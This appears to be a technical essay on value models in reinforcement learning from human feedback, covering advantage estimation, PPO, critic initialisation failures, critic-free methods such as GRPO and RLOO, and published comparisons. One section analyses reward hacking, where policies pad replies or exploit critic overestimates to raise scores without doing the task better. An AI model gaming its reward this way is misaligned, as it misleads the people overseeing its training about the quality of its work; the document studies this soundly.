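Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", a task with only one decision, because each prompt gets one response and one score. This description fits the reward model, which scores the response as a whole. But their algorithm also uses a penalty for each token and a value model, which treats the response as many decisions.

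### Dividing the final score among the tokens

For the token at time t, generalised advantage estimation is the fading sum of TD errors described earlier:

Â_t = Σ (γλ)ˡ δ_{t+l}, summed from l = 0 to the end of the text

Schulman and colleagues (2015) show that this sum is a weighted average of estimates that look different distances ahead. The k-step estimate is k observed rewards plus the discounted prediction at the end, minus V(s_t). The weights are (1−λ), (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on, and in a finite text the longest estimate gets the remaining weight. The TD error from l steps ahead appears in every estimate that reaches that far, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ.

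Suppose "Not Sydney but Canberra" is four tokens, one per word, not counting the end marker. The value model predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after "Not", 0.3 after "Not Sydney" and 0.8 after "Not Sydney but". The reward model gives the finished answer 1.0. With γ = 1 and no penalty, the advantages are as follows.

| Token | Value before it | TD error (Â at λ = 0) | Â at λ = 0.95 | Â at λ = 1 |
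|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| but | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For "Sydney", the calculation at λ = 0.95 is

−0.3 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95² × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

The policy becomes less likely to write "Sydney" at this point if λ is below 0.5, because the advantage is negative, and more likely if λ is above 0.5, because the advantage is positive.

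Which sign is right depends on whether the prediction of 0.3 is correct. If it is, "Sydney" was a mistake, with a true advantage of −0.3, and the policy happened to recover. An estimate with λ = 1 credits the word for that recovery. This error would average out over many answers that begin "Not Sydney", because their average score would be 0.3. But if the true value after "Not Sydney" is 0.7, the true advantage is +0.1, and with λ = 0 the policy would learn to avoid a harmless word. A larger sample of answers wouldn't help unless the value model also improved.

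The four TD errors add up to 0.5, which is the final score minus the first prediction. Changing the predictions in between would redistribute this total among the tokens but not change it. Schulman and colleagues describe TD errors as a form of reward shaping, because the errors turn one late reward into a reward at every step. This kind of shaping is safer than the kind that failed in Mountain Car, which added predicted praise at each step. Here each prediction is added once and subtracted once, so a policy can't accumulate reward by going back and forth between states with high values.

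The cancellation is complete only at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, the weight of later TD errors halves about every 14 tokens. In the first token's advantage, the last TD error has a weight of about 9 percent for a 48-token summary and almost zero for a 1,000-token answer. The policy's updates for the beginning of a long answer therefore depend mainly on how the value model's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

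### Updating the policy and the value model

These advantages usually feed into proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the basic policy gradient, each batch of data is good for only one update, because after that the data come from an outdated policy. This is wasteful when generating the data is expensive. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made it possible to take several steps on the same batch by limiting how much each action can gain from them. Let ρ be the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. PPO maximises the average of

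min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit. A common setting is ε = 0.2. At the start of an update ρ is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, Â∇log π.

Suppose the old policy gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is 0.36, raising the probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage is −0.3, lowering it helps only down to 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if the advantage is positive but updates for other tokens have pushed the probability down to 0.07, the gradient still raises it. The clip does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, because all tokens share the network's parameters and an update for one token can change the probabilities of others.

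Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty for changing the policy averaged 0.74. Without either restriction, the average was −0.39. This is good evidence for restricting the updates, but it comes from robot control, not text.

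The value model trains on the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction for each unfinished text and a target, which is usually the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the example, the targets at λ = 1 are 1.0 for all four states, so the value model learns to predict the final score. At λ = 0 they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, and only the last uses the reward model's score. At λ = 0.95 they are about 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.0. The differences from 1.0 are small in a text of four tokens but grow with the length of the text.

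### The set-up from 2019 to 2022

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a reward model, a penalty for drift and PPO. The reward model was a language model with a new linear layer. The penalty coefficient β was either fixed or adjusted during training to keep the drift at a chosen level. The policy and the value function shared one network.

In their 2020 summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the value model so that value updates wouldn't damage the policy early in training, when the value model still has much to learn. Separate networks reached clearly higher reward-model scores than a shared one, but needed more memory. The comparison didn't measure whether people preferred the resulting summaries.

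A separate value model could also start as a copy of the reward model, and this became the standard choice. It is a natural choice because both models read text and output a single number, and the reward model already contains information about what people like. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, reward model and value model of the same size, with either 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters each. They set γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, and trained each policy on a million summaries, with four passes over each batch.

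InstructGPT kept most of this design, but its policy and value model did not always match in size. The policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters, and all of them were trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a value model that started as a copy of it. The largest actor was about 29 times the size of its critic. Ouyang and colleagues found that larger reward models could fit the comparisons better but trained less stably, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the value model. A large value model would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Training used no discounting, a clipping parameter ε of 0.2, and one pass over each batch of 512 outputs.

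People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was based on, 85 percent of the time. These results show that the training process as a whole worked, but they don't measure how much the value model contributed.

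Starting the value model as a copy of the reward model has a weakness. The reward model was trained only on finished outputs, so nothing in its training corrected its scores for unfinished ones. In the example, it may give "Not Sydney" a low score because the answer is incomplete. A newly copied value model will give the same low score, although it is supposed to predict how the answer will turn out. Its prediction of 0.3 could then have little to do with whether "Sydney" was a good choice.

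### What has changed since

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) still describes setting λ = 0.95 and starting the value model from the reward model as common practice, but it recommends training the value model on a fixed policy first and using λ = 1 for its targets. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), PPO-style methods have since fallen out of favour, and many developers now estimate advantages without a critic, by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. That paper's critic starts from a general language model instead of a reward model, and it writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) needs neither a separate reward model nor a value model.

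Yuan and colleagues and Shan and colleagues also change the source of the score. They train models on mathematics problems and use a program to check the final answer instead of human comparisons. The value model then predicts the chance that an unfinished solution will pass the check. Checking answers with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but it works only for tasks with answers that a program can check. This excludes most of what people asked InstructGPT to do. Nearly half of its prompts asked for open-ended writing, and another 11 percent asked for ideas.

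## How value models fail and whether they are worth keeping

A value model copied from a reward model can ruin training before the value model has had time to learn. Yuan and colleagues saw this when training a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which need long chains of reasoning. They followed common practice, with a copied value model and λ = 0.95. As soon as training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. A program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward did not favour short answers, and the problem had to come from the advantages.

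### Bad starting values

This happened because a copied reward model undervalues unfinished text, as in the "Not Sydney" example. The model's predictions therefore rose as an answer grew, and each rise produced a positive TD error. Yuan and colleagues found that the earliest tokens got the largest positive advantages. They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens, and so shorter answers.

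The earlier formula for critic errors suggests a more direct explanation. Suppose that stopping now and carrying on would both lead to an average score of 0.4, but the value model predicts only 0.1 for any unfinished text. Stopping earns the actual score, so its average advantage is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Carrying on leads to another unfinished text, also valued at 0.1. If a hundred more tokens follow, the final TD error has a weight of less than 1 percent at λ = 0.95, and the estimated advantage of carrying on is close to zero, so the policy learns to stop.

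Yuan and colleagues' first repair is to train the value model before the policy. They freeze the policy, generate answers with it and fit the value model to the answers' final scores. The value model's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, as it learned which partial answers were promising. With this pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

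They also set λ = 1 for the value model's targets, because at λ = 0.95 the final score hardly reaches the early tokens of a long answer. For the policy, they keep λ below 1 to limit noise.

The combined method is called VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO). With a context of 8,000 tokens, it scored 41.9 percent on AIME, compared with 5.6 percent for standard PPO and 35.8 percent for GRPO, a method without a value model. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 percent and GRPO 38.9. (The paper's introduction gives a jump from 5.6 to 49.0, which mixes the two context lengths.)

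These results don't show how much each repair contributed, because no reported run used λ = 1 for the critic without pretraining. One run, labelled as VC-PPO without separate λ values, scored 29.4 percent. Three of its four benchmark scores match those of a run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, so they are probably the same run. If so, the result shows that λ = 1 is too noisy for the policy, but not that the critic needs λ = 1.

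Automatic checks produced all these rewards. The mismatch should also occur with human feedback, since the practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model comes from there. It is probably less harmful there, because answers tend to be shorter and the penalty for drift, which Yuan and colleagues switched off, keeps the policy near its starting point. InstructGPT's value models also started as copies of a reward model, and its training succeeded.

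### An untrained critic

Random starting values can be just as harmful. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones from screenshots. The reward came from a language model that judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and its judgments matched human labels on about 90 percent of 296 recorded attempts.

The policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialised. True values in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, but random predictions can fall outside that range. A warm-up that trained only the critic prevented the collapse. Starting the critic with a bias of 0.1 and no random variation also prevented it, and the policy learned faster than with the warm-up because it could begin updating at once.

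A crude initial guess can work if the critic predicts the same value everywhere. If every prediction is 0.1, γ = 1, and reward comes only at the end, every TD error before the last is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The critic then provides no information at first, but it doesn't create false differences between actions.

Beechey and colleagues found a similar advantage in a predictable error when a system crash cut an attempt short. Bootstrapping from the critic's prediction at that point led to slower learning and lower success rates than assuming the rest of the attempt was worth nothing. They still recommend a warm-up in case the starting bias is wrong, but it may not always be necessary. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, saw no benefit from one in a test on 1,460 mathematics problems.

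The phone experiments used one model and mostly the same eight tasks, but random predictions are dangerous wherever the reward comes from. The figure of 0.1 won't necessarily carry over to a reward model trained on human preferences, because its scores have no natural range. A safe constant would have to be close to the average score of the starting policy's outputs. Otherwise, stopping would again look better or worse than carrying on.

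### Flat values

A value model can also start well and still miss the points where an answer goes right or wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, took 64 answers to mathematics problems and cut each off at 19 points. From every point, the policy finished the answer 128 to 256 times, and a program checked the results. The share of correct completions from a point is a good estimate of the true value there.

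These estimates often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed or moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. They also saw it in FrozenLake, a simple grid game with known true values, where the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

One cause they propose is that every token in an answer has the same target. This follows from setting λ = 1, the repair that VC-PPO uses against a different failure. If v is the prediction at each token, v̄ their average and R the final score, the loss for one answer splits into two parts:

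average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any variation adds to the loss.

Correct predictions still have a lower loss than flat ones on average. Suppose an answer has a value of 0.5 until a key step, which raises it to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.1 with equal probability. If the step goes well but the final answer is wrong, the correct predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 have an average loss of 0.53, while predicting 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. Training on that answer pushes the critic toward flat predictions. Over many answers, though, the correct predictions have an average loss of 0.17, while the flat ones still have 0.25. The variance term can therefore slow learning when the critic sees few answers that pass through similar states, but it can't explain flattening that would persist with unlimited data and a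 sufficiently flexible critic.

The other proposed cause is that neighbouring states are nearly identical. Two partial answers that differ by one token have similar representations inside the critic and produce similar updates. An answer of 8,000 tokens therefore yields thousands of nearly identical updates, all based on a single outcome. Li and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it stayed high throughout training but fell with the distance between tokens.

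Their fix, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, plus a fourth at 95 percent for long answers. The critic still makes a prediction for every token. Its error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three main points. The critic was trained at those same points, so these results don't show how well it tracks changes between them.

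The policy improved as well. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6 percent with SP³O, 37.6 with standard PPO and 39.3 with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.5, 48.5 and 47.9. Training at three, four or eight points worked better than training at 16 or 64.

The result with randomly placed points raises doubts about the explanation. Three random points gave 36.6 percent, slightly worse than standard PPO. Random points limit the variance term to just as few predictions, and they usually lie far apart in an answer of several thousand tokens, so they should have helped too if the two proposed causes fully explained the improvement.

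Flat values may hurt the policy even when it uses λ = 1. The value model is then only a baseline, so its errors don't change the average policy gradient, but Li and colleagues argue that these errors still add noise to any finite batch. PPO also takes several steps on the same batch, and the size of an advantage affects how soon a token reaches the clipping limit, so the baseline can change the average result of a whole PPO update.

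A reward model trained on human feedback also gives one score per output, so the same flattening could occur. The penalty for drift would make the targets differ slightly between tokens. Li and colleagues tested only automatically checked rewards and set that penalty to zero.

### Critics that reason first

Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary value models lack the capacity to predict value accurately. Such a model makes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can carry out in sequence. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more steps than that, however large the model. Reasoning in writing before predicting gives the model more steps. The results do not show, however, that estimating the value of partial solutions to ordinary mathematics problems requires the extra steps.

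They therefore trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed policy would succeed, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. Ordinary critics had about the same error at every size, and their results varied sharply between seeds. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower error at every size, improved with size, and varied less between seeds.

In the full method, GenAC, a program divides each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. The critic reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a value between 0 and 1. The critic learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the final score and v is the critic's prediction.

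The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which policy will finish the answer. Without training for this task, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 with this information and 0.164 without it. The trained critic, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 0.051. Given eight possible next segments, the trained critic picked the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for random choice.

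The gains for the policy were smaller. GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, with automatically checked rewards. Three runs of VC-PPO averaged 50.9 percent, and three of GRPO averaged 50.0. Shan and colleagues say GenAC is clearly distinguished from both, but they report only one run of it, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.2. GenAC's lead came from two benchmarks, and at least one VC-PPO run beat it on each of the other four.

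They estimate that each training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. Using longer segments or training the critic on fewer of its predictions would reduce the computation. The comparison gave every method the same number of training steps, so it doesn't show what GRPO could have achieved with equal computation.

For human feedback, such a critic would have to predict a reward model's score for an unfinished text. That may be harder to reason about than whether a calculation will be correct. Shan and colleagues leave extensions beyond mathematics to future work.

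### Can a value model resist reward hacking?

Shan and colleagues also claim that value models resist reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. They argue that a value estimate works as a baseline and so doesn't change the objective on average. By contrast, they say, when a model rewards each intermediate step, the policy can gain by producing steps that the model overrates.

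The argument is correct when the critic serves only as a baseline. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final score minus V(s), so the policy gains nothing by reaching a state that the critic overvalues. GenAC trained its policy with λ = 1.

With a smaller λ, the policy can exploit the value model's errors. Suppose the model overvalues every partial answer that contains "let me double-check" by 0.2. At λ = 0.95, with a hundred tokens still to come, the token that completes the phrase gets an undeserved bonus of almost 0.2. The policy then uses the phrase more often until training on new scores corrects the error.

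Neither kind of critic corrects a wrong reward, such as one that overrates padded summaries. If padded summaries score 1.5, plain ones score 1.0 and the policy pads half the time, an accurate value model predicts 1.25. Padding then has an advantage of +0.25 and plain writing −0.25, so the policy learns to pad. A better value model makes these advantage estimates less noisy, which could even make the policy learn to pad faster. Shan and colleagues didn't test their claim, and their automatically checked rewards would have been poorly suited to testing it.

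In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a good value model can compensate for errors in the reward. They trained dialogue assistants with a reward model learned from annotated dialogues. With both PPO and GRPO, the assistants wrote increasingly long replies to raise their scores, and their performance collapsed.

VRPO trains the value model with extra losses based on next-word predictions, which keep its attention on important words. It also adds a bottleneck that limits how much information about the text can reach the value model's prediction. With these changes, reply length stayed almost constant. The final average performance, as judged by GPT-4o, was 83.8 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for PPO and 36.2 percent for GRPO.

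A value model could have this effect if λ is below 1. The advantages of early tokens would then depend mainly on its predictions, and if the bottleneck kept it from representing length, padding would be reinforced only weakly. This protection comes from bias, because the policy follows the value model's estimates instead of the reward model's scores. It helps only if the bottleneck removes more of the reward's errors than of people's real preferences.

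VRPO scored much higher than PPO and GRPO, but it is less clear whether it improved the assistant or only prevented its decline. Zhu and colleagues report a rise from 85.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 88.1, which is hard to reconcile with a final average of 83.8. Because they used a learned reward model, their test is more relevant to human feedback than the mathematics studies are. It also shows that removing the critic doesn't fix a faulty reward, since GRPO, which has no critic, did worst.

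### Doing without a critic

COACH had already removed the learned critic by using a trainer's feedback as the advantage. Language-model methods remove it by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. If four summaries score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first has an advantage of 2 − 0.67 = 1.33. The other summaries don't depend on the first, so using their average score as a baseline adds no bias.

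Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The first summary's advantage is then (2 − 1)/0.61, or about 1.6. The division can magnify trivial differences. In a group of two, outputs with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as outputs with scores of 5 and −5. This is especially a concern with learned reward models, because small differences between their scores may be mostly noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

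*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives memory as one reason to drop the critic, since a separate value model can be as large as the policy. The paper also describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true only when something else, such as a program that checks answers, supplies the scores. Dropping the critic also saves computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GRPO step takes 56 percent as much computation as a PPO step on the same number of tokens. A method without a value model also can't be harmed by bad initial value estimates.

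The RLOO baseline is noisier when the group is small. If scores for a prompt have variance σ², the RLOO advantage has variance σ² × k/(k − 1) for k outputs, which is twice σ² with two outputs and about 7 percent more than σ² with 16. Predicting the expected score exactly from the prompt alone would give σ², so with a large group, a critic can improve much on RLOO only if it predicts how the expected score changes within the answer.

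One objection to these methods is that they give every token in an output the same advantage. Beechey and colleagues call this "inevitably detrimental" in long interactions, but they don't test the claim. A correct first step gets a negative advantage when the solution fails and a positive one when it succeeds, and with RLOO the policy gradient is still right on average. The main problem is that the gradient estimates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of decisions that influence the score.

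VinePPO reduces this noise without a learned critic. It stops at intermediate points in an output, has the policy finish the output several times from each point, and uses the average score as that point's value. Li and colleagues used the same method to check their critics, but with far more continuations. If a partial solution has an even chance of success, averaging four continuations gives a standard error of 0.25. Shan and colleagues estimate that even with only four continuations per segment, VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much computation per step as PPO.

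With human feedback, a reward model can score all these extra outputs without taking up human time. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that Nvidia's Llama 3 Nemotron 70B was aligned with RLOO, and DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLOO, with only two outputs per prompt, as its baseline for training with a reward model. This shows that RLOO has become a normal choice for such training, but not that it beats a good critic.

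### The defenders' reply

Qi and colleagues argue that the problem is how researchers train critics. Their method, BPCO, generates one output per prompt, so 1,024 outputs can cover 1,024 different prompts, compared with 64 for a method that generates 16 outputs per prompt.

Qi and colleagues developed their method on problems that the starting model could already solve, so that any failure to reach nearly full reward would point to a fault in the training. Standard PPO collapsed. Its clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so at ε = 0.2 the probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 but only from 0.001 to 0.0012. When they limited the absolute change instead, training was stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors affect the policy. They then made four more changes.

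- They limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, from 0 to 1. Before this, some predictions had fallen far outside it.
- They trained the critic on final scores, as VC-PPO does. With λ = 0.99, the critic had seemed to fit its targets almost perfectly while the policy was still unstable, because those targets contained its own earlier predictions.
- They stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation in each batch. Advantages should shrink as the policy approaches its best performance, but the division scales the remaining noise back up.
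- They adjusted the policy's λ to the length of the output, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L) for L tokens. The final TD error then has a weight of about 8 percent in the first token's advantage, whether the output has 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

Qi and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 mathematics problems. BPCO outperformed both Dr. GRPO with 16 outputs per prompt and a critic that already used final scores and a length-adjusted λ. All the methods had the same total number of outputs and the same limit on policy changes, so this is a fairer test of the critic than most. On programming problems with continuous scores, *EasyPPO* (2026) also links more accurate critics to better policies. Neither result involves human preferences.

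Some of these repairs would be easier to use with human feedback than others. Training the critic on final scores requires only a score for each output. Limiting its predictions requires a known range of scores, which a reward model lacks unless the developer imposes one. Qi and colleagues also let the critic see the reference answer, which sped up learning but led to earlier overfitting in the small test. Open-ended writing has no reference answer, but a list of grading criteria could take its place. Qi and colleagues report that BPCO also improves learning with such criteria.

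### Direct comparisons

The table shows results from four studies that compared GRPO with both a simpler and an improved critic. All scores are percentages and are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Source of reward | GRPO | Simpler critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Program | 35.8 | 5.6 | 41.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Program | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
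| Li and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Program | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Shan and colleagues | Program | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Learned reward model | 36.2 | 40.1 | 83.8 |

The simpler critic is standard PPO in every row except Shan and colleagues', where it is VC-PPO. Standard PPO did worse than GRPO in two of its four rows, so developers had good reason to drop the critic. The improved critics beat GRPO by about 2 to 6 points in the mathematics studies. In every case, the team that proposed the improved critic also ran the comparison, and such teams usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

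Training with preference-based rewards can succeed with a value model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used PPO with 17 reward models to train the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. The best result beat the 60.3 of a model trained on the same kind of preference data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO and DPO differ in much more than the critic, so this comparison doesn't show what the value model contributed. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. This suggests that developers working with human preferences should check the match between reward model and policy before blaming the critic.

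Group comparisons are also much harder to use when a person gives feedback directly. They need several attempts from the same starting point, such as a language model's 16 answers to one prompt. A prosthetic arm can't return to the same moment in a movement 16 times, and its wearer wouldn't want to rate every attempt. The baseline then has to come from a learned critic or, as in COACH, from the trainer's own sense of what the learner usually does.
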